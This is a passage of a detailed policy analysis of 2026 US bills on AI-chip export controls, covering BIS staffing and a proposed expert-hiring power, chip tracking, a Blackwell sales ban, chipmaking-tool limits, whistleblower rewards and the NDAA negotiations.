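The number of applications processed fell by about as much as the number of staff, so the departures could explain much of the decline. But officials also told licensing officers to stop all processing for a time in early 2025, and companies filed fewer applications that year, down 15 percent from 2024 according to the person familiar with BIS's operations. That person also blamed the 43-day government shutdown, but it can't explain the fall in BIS's annual figures, because it began the day after the fiscal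 year they cover ended.

Kessler may be another cause. Several people told Bloomberg that he had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, though BIS handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual ones. William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the only reliable way for a company to get an answer was to send a senior official to meet the under secretary. The White House describes the same approach as an end to rubber-stamping. If applications are waiting for Kessler's review, hiring engineers to assess them faster would only increase the number waiting for him.

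Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, put these complaints to Lutnick and Kessler nine days before Husted and Warner introduced their bills. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked how many people had left BIS and whether their departures had caused the delays. She also pointed out that BIS had added no names to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, after adding 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023.

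### Which experts BIS lacks

BIS told GAO that in a March 2024 assessment it had identified a need for more enforcement and technical experts. When GAO asked for the analysis behind the assessment, BIS did not supply the model it had used to calculate the numbers. GAO found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. Officials couldn't confirm how BIS had used the 2016 plan after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it were gone. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to make a new plan.

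Senior engineers, division directors and top experts on the EAR were among those who had left BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). In the Office of Congressman Jefferson Shreve's *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (2026), Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, said the loss of technical experts had "significantly undermined" BIS's ability to run the controls.

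The 2027 request includes 38 specialised engineers and technical experts. They would decide whether an item needs a licence and testify in criminal cases, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). In a smuggling trial, for example, an engineer may have to explain to a jury how to calculate a chip's performance score and why the chip was over the limit.

BIS also needs people who know how its rules fit together. In January 2025, to stop front companies from ordering chips for Huawei, it told chip factories such as TSMC to presume that the advanced chips they export need a licence unless they have made certain checks. That rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another rule, which the Trump administration later said it would not enforce. Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) that this had accidentally reopened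 the gap the January rule was meant to close. If she is right, BIS needed an expert on the EAR at least as much as a chip designer.

### What S. 5379 allows

Under the U.S. Senate text, the under secretary "may" study BIS's skills each year. The study would identify rare expertise that BIS has had difficulty hiring through the civil service and whose absence limits its work. BIS may then appoint people with that expertise. The study is optional, but BIS has to identify a gap before it can hire anyone to fill it.

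The bill waives the federal laws on competitive examinations, candidate ranking and veterans' preference. BIS could offer an engineer a job without advertising the post or scoring other applicants. It would still have to check the person's background and qualifications.

The new hires must come from outside the civil service. BIS could recruit from Nvidia, a university or a national laboratory run by a contractor, but it couldn't use this power to hire an engineer from the Pentagon or raise the pay of one it already employs. It could also rehire licensing officers who left the government in 2025. That might be the quickest way to recover some of the expertise it lost, if both the officers and BIS's leaders were willing.

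The bill would cap both base pay and total pay. Base pay would not exceed the maximum for the government's senior-level specialists, which in 2026 is about $228,000 at agencies with a certified system for appraising them and about $210,000 elsewhere. The bill would also allow locality pay, a supplement for expensive areas, but senior-level specialists stopped receiving it in 2009, so this may add nothing. Total pay, including bonuses, would not exceed the vice president's official salary, about $292,000.

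Most civil servants are on a pay scale that stops at about $197,000, so the bill would let BIS offer up to $31,000 more in base pay. That could matter to a professor or an engineer at a small company. An experienced chip designer at Nvidia, who is paid partly in shares, would probably still take a large pay cut.

Each appointment can last up to five years. BIS's power to make appointments ends five years after the bill becomes law, but people already appointed may finish their terms. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, BIS could appoint someone in December 2031 who stayed until December 2036.

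BIS must report to four congressional committees within 180 days and then every year. In each report, it must list the gaps, state how many experts it hired and what they achieved, and describe its efforts to find the same skills within the civil service. It must also assess its long-term staffing needs, which could finally produce something like the plan GAO recommended.

### How far 25 people would go

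The sponsors' limit is small compared with almost any measure of BIS's size, but less small compared with the number of engineers BIS says it needs.

| Compared with | Number | 25 experts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All funded posts, 2024 | 585 | 4% |
| Posts in Export Administration, 2024 | 218 | 11% |
| Fall in staff since 2024 | 101 | 25% |
| Engineers and technical experts in the 2027 request | 38 | 66% |
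| All posts in the 2027 request | 1,077 | 2% |

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, and 25 more people would not speed up that work much. They could help more with problems that need one or two people with rare knowledge. Someone who has run a chip factory could judge whether SMIC's reported yields are plausible, which would help with the report on China's AI that S. 5382 requires. A cloud engineer could advise on how to detect a Chinese company renting chips through a Malaysian intermediary.

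The bill provides no money. BIS wants $11.7 million for its 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each, presumably including benefits and equipment. At that rate, 25 experts would cost $7.7 million a year, about 3 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. BIS could afford that, but it would have less to spend on ordinary licensing officers, whom it is also short of.

### The House text and a missing paragraph

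Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Kamlager-Dove introduced the House version, H.R. 7003, in January 2026. It has the same limits on pay and numbers but differs on several other points.

| | S. 5379 | H.R. 7003 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest appointment | Five years | Five years, plus one if the under secretary finds it necessary for national security or foreign policy |
| Ethics and conflict-of-interest laws | States that they still apply | Doesn't mention them |
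| Long-term staffing needs | BIS must assess them in each report | No such requirement |
| Committees that receive the reports | Four | Three |
| Existing appointments when the power ends | Continue to the end of their terms | Clearly protected only if the under secretary ends the power early |

The extra year could help in a long investigation. If BIS's only expert on a chip technology left just before a trial, prosecutors might have to find another witness.

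The Senate drafters removed this extension but seem to have left in a reference to it by mistake. Under the closing clause, an expert's remaining time includes "any extension made under paragraph (2)" of the subsection on terms of service, but that subsection is a single sentence with no paragraph (2). The mistake would probably have no effect, since BIS can't grant an extension under a paragraph that doesn't exist. Still, Congress should restore the paragraph or delete the reference.

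H.R. 7003 also contains two incorrect cross-references. It limits the number of experts BIS can hire under "subsection (b)(1)", but the power to hire them is in subsection (a), and (b)(1) limits how long they can serve. It also refers to a time limit in subsection (c), but that subsection is about pay. Both references would be correct in the Defense Department's older law on hiring experts, which suggests that the drafters copied that law without changing the numbering. Shreve offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the NDAA in June, and the version the House published repeats both mistakes.

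### Similar powers at other agencies

The Defense Department has had a similar power since 2003. It may employ up to 2,500 outside experts at a time, a hundred times as many as BIS could under the bill, but seems to have used only a small part of that number. Even with the legal power to hire quickly, BIS would still need candidates and the money to pay them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a more encouraging example. A 1998 law let it hire up to 20 scientists and engineers from outside the government for a few years each. Congress later made the arrangement permanent and raised the limit to more than 100. But DARPA gives many of its temporary experts a budget and lets them choose which research to fund. BIS's experts would mostly advise officials who could ignore them, which may make the jobs harder to fill.

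An agency can take years to start using such a power. In December 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a separate hiring and pay system for cybersecurity experts. The department had to write regulations first, and it launched the system in November 2021. S. 5379 doesn't require regulations, so BIS could start much sooner, but a similar delay would outlast the five years the bill allows.

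BIS has also had some success with temporary posts. It created 57 with emergency money that Congress provided after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and GAO found that it later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. This suggests that a temporary job can lead to a long career at BIS, but it is only a partial precedent because the posts carried no special pay, and half or more were in licensing and the rest in enforcement. S. 5379 has no similar route, so an expert who wanted to stay after five years would have to compete for an ordinary job, usually at lower pay.

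### Experts from the chip industry

BIS regulates the companies that employ many of the people it needs. An engineer from Nvidia might own Nvidia shares, have friends at the company and hope to go back.

Federal law deals with some of this. An official who owned more than a small amount of Nvidia stock would generally have to sell it or stay out of decisions that affect its value. For a year, the engineer would normally also have to stay out of cases in which Nvidia was a party, such as its licence applications. After leaving BIS, an expert whose base pay had been above about $197,000 couldn't lobby the bureau for a year. H.R. 7003 doesn't mention these laws, but they would still apply because the bill waives only rules on hiring and pay.

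The rules are weaker when an official works on policy. The one-year restriction covers only cases with specific parties, so it doesn't apply to a regulation that sets a performance threshold for all AI chips. An engineer who had sold all their Nvidia shares could therefore help set the threshold that determines which Nvidia chips can go to China. BIS could ask its experts to stay out of such work for longer, or publish the advice they gave, but the bill doesn't require it to do either.

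Keeping industry out can also deprive BIS of expertise. Reinsch argues that only people who work in high-tech research and manufacturing know what is happening there, and that BIS has cut its staff off from them by telling officials not to stay in contact with companies. The technical advisory committees through which outside specialists advise BIS have become inactive. A bipartisan Senate bill from June 2026 would use such committees to bring in outside expertise (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Committee members can keep their industry jobs, so their conflicts of interest may be greater than those of a full-time official who has sold their shares. But they don't make decisions, and BIS could hear from several competing companies at once.

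### Unequal pay

A licensing officer with 15 years at BIS could be training a newcomer who earns much more. The officer might reasonably resent that, especially after two years in which many colleagues left. The higher pay is only for people from outside the civil service, so the officer would have to resign and reapply to get it.

The problem would be limited because BIS could hire at most 25 experts, and BIS could reduce it by reserving the highest salaries for skills that its existing staff clearly lack. Congress could go further by letting BIS raise the pay of current employees with the same skills. Keeping an experienced engineer may well be cheaper than replacing one, and it avoids the months a newcomer needs to learn the EAR.

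### When leaders don't want enforcement

More experts would make little difference if the people in charge didn't act on their work. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) presented evidence that this had happened. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators began passing cases to the FBI out of frustration with interference from Lutnick and others. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had quoted former officials describing "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick.

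Kessler had given Congress a very different account in July. He pointed to the sharp rise in penalties in 2025 and said BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties in 2026 as in all of 2025. BIS agents also helped to obtain the Super Micro indictment, which concerns AI servers. But the largest settlements he listed, with Applied Materials and Cadence, were about chipmaking machines and design software, so they don't rebut the allegation that officials held back cases about Nvidia's chips.

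The Entity List is a clearer example of a problem new experts might not solve. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. If that is right, someone had already done the analysis, and BIS's leaders or the White House chose not to act on it, perhaps to protect the trade truce with China.

S. 5379 gives all of its powers to the under secretary, who would decide which skills BIS needs, whether to study them and whom to hire. An under secretary who hired no one would only have to say so in the yearly reports. A later one might use the hiring power more fully, but if the bill became law in early 2027, the administration that takes office in January 2029 would have only about three years before that power expired.

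## Bills that would restrict chip sales directly, and what Congress had done by December 2026

The four August bills leave decisions about chip sales with the president and the officials who run BIS. Several other bills in the same Congress would take some of those decisions away from them. By 3 December 2026, according to news reports, leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three of the stronger bills, none of them a Husted–Warner bill, into the annual defence bill.

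### A ban on the most advanced chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the only one of these bills that would forbid sales of AI chips outright. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, the same month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Mast modelled it on the law that has let Congress review large arms sales since 1976. According to the committee, the bill would also write into law some of the security conditions BIS put on the H200. In January the committee added a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

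Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version in late April with Warren and four other senators from both parties. It would bar exports of the most capable chips to foreign adversaries, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Before other advanced chips could go to an adversary, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer wouldn't support the adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and that the sale wouldn't reduce the American lead. The bill would also speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

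Negotiators have since changed the terms. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern". Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

The ban would change little at first, because BIS already doesn't license Blackwell sales to China. But the president can now reverse that policy by having BIS rewrite a rule, as he did for the H200, whereas under the ban he would need a new law. If he signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, the ban would last until at least 20 June 2028. By then Blackwell chips would be well behind Nvidia's best, so a sale that Congress now considers dangerous might seem less so.

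The 30-day window matters more for the H200, which the bill would not ban. If the window works as it does for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wanted to license H200s could probably do so unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override the veto. Still, Congress would learn of each sale in advance, and exporters would face a month of public argument.

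### Tracking chips abroad

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to help the government find out where their chips end up. Under the negotiated terms Faisal describes, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Inventory monitoring means checking that a buyer still has the chips it bought.

An exporter could check a chip's location without a satellite receiver by measuring how quickly the chip replies to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The reply has to carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Otherwise,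 a smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to reply in its place.

A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from a chip that hasn't moved. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it never replies. BIS would then know only that the chip was missing, but it would find out much sooner than if it relied on press reports that appeared two years later. This information would also help with the estimate that the China AI Power Report Act requires of how much of China's compute comes from diverted chips.

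Nvidia has started to do some of this voluntarily. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, noted that the announcement came days before the company's chief executive was due to testify to Congress. A law would also apply to Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia couldn't drop the requirement once attention had passed.

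### Renting chips over the internet

A location check wouldn't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, since the chips would be where they were supposed to be. Senators Dave McCormick (R-Pennsylvania) and Ron Wyden (D-Oregon) introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would address this case by amending ECRA so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its export.

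According to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*, BIS could require a licence when a "foreign person of concern" wanted to use controlled technology through the cloud in a way that posed a national security risk. The term covers people and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The risks the senators had in mind include training AI models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out automated cyberattacks or evade human oversight. The bill would not oblige BIS to require these licences.

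BIS issued a rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies in November 2026, before the bill passed. McCormick had argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The rule seems to avoid that problem by controlling the chips in the data centre instead of the customer's use of them.

A cloud company might still argue that BIS had exceeded its authority, although ECRA makes such lawsuits difficult. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency addresses public comments, and could later weaken or withdraw it. The Remote Access Security Act would make BIS's authority clear, but BIS could still choose not to use it. Faisal reports that the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act includes language on remote access that McCormick supports, so part of his proposal may become law without the separate bill.

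### Chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would affect the chips China makes for itself. To make them, China still depends on foreign machines, especially lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and equipment from Japan's Tokyo Electron. If the United States restricts a machine that its allies continue to sell, American toolmakers lose sales and SMIC still gets its equipment.

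Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill, and a bipartisan group of senators followed with a companion bill in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). The bill would have the secretaries of commerce and state review which machines and parts China can't easily replace and which Chinese factories make advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

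Under the negotiated terms, allied governments would get 150 days to align their controls with American ones. A signature on 20 December would give the Netherlands and Japan until 19 May 2027. After that, the United States would presumably use its power over foreign goods made with American technology, as it already does with chips from Taiwan.

The bill also covers servicing. A factory's machines need maintenance and spare parts, so cutting off the maker's engineers could gradually reduce the output of equipment that SMIC bought legally years ago. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it, so ASML would now need American permission for the work. The effect would depend on how often BIS granted permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

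The MATCH Act could do more than any of the other bills to limit China's chip supply over several years, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese buyers more reason to buy Huawei's. It also depends most on other governments.

### Rewards for reporting smuggling

Another of Warner's export-control bills is much further along than the August package. He and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office, describes a programme at BIS modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud.

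A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected. For a penalty the size of the $252.5 million Applied Materials settlement, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. Few employees of a smuggling network could earn that much by staying quiet. Federal employees couldn't claim a reward for information they learned through their official duties.

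BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Export-control fines would pay for the rewards and for running the programme, but perhaps not for the investigations. Any surplus would go to the Treasury. BIS's agents already have heavy caseloads, so a large number of tips could slow their other work.

The whistleblower programme would work better with the ten-year time limit in S. 5380. Under the present limit, someone who reports a six-year-old shipment will usually get no reward, because BIS can no longer impose a fine.

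### How the bills compare with the August package

In the Senate texts, the China AI Power Report Act is officially titled a bill "to require a report", and the ADVERSARIES Act is titled a bill "to require an analysis". The other two August bills help BIS enforce existing rules.

| Bill | Kind of measure | What it would forbid, require or allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban and congressional review | Forbids Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences |
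| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking tools | Restricts sales and servicing of advanced machines, including those made by allies |
| Chip Security Act | Condition on exports | Requires tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad |
| Remote Access Security Act | New power for BIS | Allows BIS to require licences for cloud access |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Help with enforcement | Requires rewards for useful tips and investigations within 60 days |
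| Ten-year limit (S. 5380) | Help with enforcement | Allows the government to bring older cases |
| BIS STRENGTH Act (S. 5379) | Help with staffing | Allows BIS to hire up to 25 outside experts at a time |
| ADVERSARIES Act (S. 5381) | Study | Requires a review of US affiliates' purchases |
| China AI Power Report Act (S. 5382) | Study | Requires four reports to Congress |

Only the first three bills would directly change what companies may sell or under what conditions. They would work together to some extent. A ban on Blackwell sales would raise the price smugglers could get, which would make tracking more useful. Better tracking would probably lead more Chinese companies to rent chips abroad instead.

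### Votes in the House Foreign Affairs Committee

The House companions to the August bills had all cleared committee before the senators introduced their own versions. The committee voted on the China report on 21 January 2026 and on the other three on 22 April, during what it called the largest export-control markup in the history of Congress. (A markup is a meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them.)

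| House bill | Vote in House committee | Date | In the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Power Report Act (H.R. 6275) | 47–0 | 21 January | S. 5382, referred to Foreign Relations |
| Ten-year limit (H.R. 8202) | 44–0 | 22 April | S. 5380, referred to Banking |
| ADVERSARIES Act (H.R. 6331) | 44–0, as amended | 22 April | S. 5381, referred to Banking |
| BIS STRENGTH Act (H.R. 7003) | 42–2 | 22 April | S. 5379, referred to Banking |
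| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | 42–2, one present | 21 January | In the reported defence-bill agreement |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | 42–0 | 26 March | In the reported defence-bill agreement |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | 36–8 | 22 April | In the reported defence-bill agreement |
| Whistleblower rewards (H.R. 6322) | 43–1 | 22 April | Senate passed its own bill in May |

The January figures come from Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the March figure from Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), and the April figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

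Committee members cast 177 votes for the four companion bills and two against, both on the hiring bill. The only votes against the AI OVERWATCH Act came from two Republicans, Representatives Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. Axios reported that many of Trump's supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority, and Roll Call reported that it had a prominent opponent in the White House.

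The committee was less united on who should make export policy. Its closest vote on 22 April was 25–19, on a bill that would let the secretaries of state, defense and energy propose rules to a board that oversees export controls. Bills to raise civil penalties and to process licence applications faster each passed 44–0.

Another bill from that day, which members approved 43–0, could overlap with the China AI Power Report Act. It would have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the chip controls on China have worked. Using the bureau would avoid one weakness of the House version of the China AI report, which would have the Commerce Department assess its own work.

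Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the White House and industry would object to the April bills, and reported that companies were already worried about limits on chipmaking tools. Those concerns may help explain the eight votes against the MATCH Act.

A committee vote only sends a bill to the full House, whose leaders don't have to schedule it. In the Senate, the August bills had made little visible progress. *S. 5382 (119th)* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup, still lists the China report bill as in committee and shows no hearings or amendments. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before a bill could go to the president. That would be easy for the ten-year limit, which has the same wording in both chambers, and harder for the China report.

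### The House defence bill

Amending the NDAA was a way to avoid these steps. House members had until 18 June to submit amendments, and the sponsors of all four companion bills did.

The House rejected the proposed terms of debate for the bill on 30 June, 198–224. It accepted a second set on 21 July, 214–211, and passed the bill 216–212 after two days on the floor, Defense Daily reported.

Members could offer only the amendments that the House Rules Committee allowed, which numbered more than 300, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Mackenzie's amendment on the ten-year limit was probably not one of them, and it is unclear whether the House adopted any of the other three. Three weeks later, IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) described the companion bills but mentioned no step for the China report after the January committee vote. This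 is weak evidence that the House had not adopted the report as part of its defence bill.

Even if the House had adopted one of the amendments, the Senate would not have had to accept it. The two chambers write separate defence bills and then negotiate a common text, which can leave out a provision found in only one bill.

### How the chip bills reached the Senate's defence bill

On 14 July, news broke that the Senate's version of the NDAA would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the three bills would be in the manager's amendment. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together before floor debate, usually after settling most objections.

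China's embassy in Washington responded that Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in the draft, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). A spokesman, Liu Chang, said that arbitrary damage to supply chains served no one's interest.

Husted and Warner introduced their bills more than three weeks after that news. The timing may partly explain why the reported agreement doesn't include the four bills, since the Senate's negotiators had already chosen their export-control measures. But the House versions had been available since the spring, so timing can't be the whole explanation. The chip bills also had sponsors with more influence over export controls, including Banks and Warren on the Banking Committee and Mast in the House.

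The chip companies still had time to stop the larger bills, as they had stopped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. That proposal by Banks would have limited shipments of powerful AI chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reports that the act's supporters failed to get it into the previous defence bill. Nvidia had lobbied against it with the White House's support.

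In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions. Others lobbied to keep them in the final bill, including the Foundation for American Innovation in its letter to Congress, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*.

By mid-October the full Senate had apparently not passed its own defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with one that had only cleared the Senate Armed Services Committee. When the Senate runs out of time like this, senior members of both chambers usually negotiate a final text in private and bring it back for a vote with little chance of amendment. That makes the approval of a few committee chairs very important.

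### The Nvidia affair

The politics changed abruptly in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies that the person is a Chinese agent. On 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, the board reinstated him and said his return posed no risk to national security. Trump claimed credit for the reinstatement, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

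The government's first policy response, the remote-access rule, came while Huang was out of the job. Dille (2026) reported it in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* on 16 November, three days before it took effect. Congress had been discussing rented data centres for months, but the affair probably made it harder for the administration to delay acting on them.

The day after that report, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defence bill without chip limits. He argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

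But many Republicans were moving the other way. By 24 November there was talk of a veto-proof majority, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that Warren and several Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if Trump persuaded others to lose interest.

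On 3 December Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had long played down the problem. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

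Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the previous year to fight his bill, and asked Huang why he now claimed to support it. Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

Paktechstan, the site that carried Faisal's article, also reported a Senate vote to subpoena Lutnick if he doesn't attend a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China. Senators could use the hearing to ask about the allegations that he and his deputies held back smuggling investigations.

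### The agreement of 3 December

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills to the NDAA shortly before he opened the hearing. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee has jurisdiction over export controls, and negotiators on the defence bill normally ask the responsible chairs before including a measure from outside the Armed Services committees. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was missing.

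The reported list contains the three bills from July: AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH. It does not include the Remote Access Security Act, Warner's whistleblower bill or the four Husted–Warner bills.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the text of the NDAA but expected to within days. The bill usually runs to more than a thousand pages, and journalists may not have noticed or reported a study of US affiliates or a hiring power for BIS. One of the four could therefore still appear in it, though there is no sign of that so far. The terms of the three chip bills could also change before the text is published.

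Both chambers must then pass the bill, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before that Congress ended. If he vetoed this one over the chip limits, Congress would have a similarly short time to respond. He might prefer to sign it, because the Blackwell ban matches his current policy and the defence bill contains much that he wants.

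### Husted's defeat and the end of this Congress

Husted lost his seat on 3 November to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who represented Ohio in the Senate from 2007 to 2025. Brown led by 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Ohio's governor had appointed Husted in January 2025 to fill the seat JD Vance left to become vice president, and Brown will serve the rest of Vance's term, until January 2029. Under Ohio law an appointed senator serves only until 15 December after the special election, so Brown may take the seat before this Congress ends.

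Husted's bills remain before their committees despite his departure, and Warner can continue to press for them. The end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 is a greater obstacle, because every bill that has not passed both chambers expires then. The whistleblower bill has passed the Senate but will also expire unless the House passes the same text first.

The ten-year limit has the best chance of becoming law separately before then. The House could pass H.R. 8202 under a fast procedure that allows little debate and requires a two-thirds majority, and the Senate could pass the same text without a recorded vote if no senator objected. The Senate passed the whistleblower bill without opposition, so this is possible. But leaders would have to find time for it in a few weeks already taken up by the defence bill and the holidays, and a single senator's objection could stop it.

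If the four bills expire, someone will have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and the committees will have to vote again. The earlier votes of 47–0 and 44–0 would make it easier to persuade the next committee to act quickly. Warner would need a new Republican partner to keep the bills bipartisan. Brown could also take an interest, since he knows BIS well from chairing the Banking Committee from 2021 to 2025.

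Warren is likely to lead that committee in the new Congress. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take control of the Senate, and three weeks after the election Cramer was already calling her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". She supports all three chip bills and has criticised BIS's loss of staff, so she would probably welcome the hiring and enforcement measures. She might also want to go further than Husted, for example by giving BIS more money or restricting purchases by US affiliates without waiting for a study.

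## The arguments over tighter controls

Hardly anyone in Washington defends chip smuggling. Huang, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that diversion "will not be tolerated", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted almost unanimously for the companions to the August bills. People disagree about whether keeping chips from China slows its AI, and those who think it doesn't have little reason to want the controls better enforced. They also disagree about whether catching smugglers matters much if Chinese companies can get similar chips legally. Those who think legal sales are the bigger problem will find the Husted–Warner bills too weak.

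### Why supporters want tighter controls

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) makes the fullest case for tighter controls. Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, accepts that China has world-class engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but he thinks it is short of compute. He cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips holds them back. A company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so Feith expects compute to decide the contest.

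He thinks the rules have serious gaps, partly because of the government's own mistakes. In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, without formally replacing it. That rule had absorbed the older limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad. For about a year, Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips that their parent companies couldn't buy. BIS didn't state that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026.

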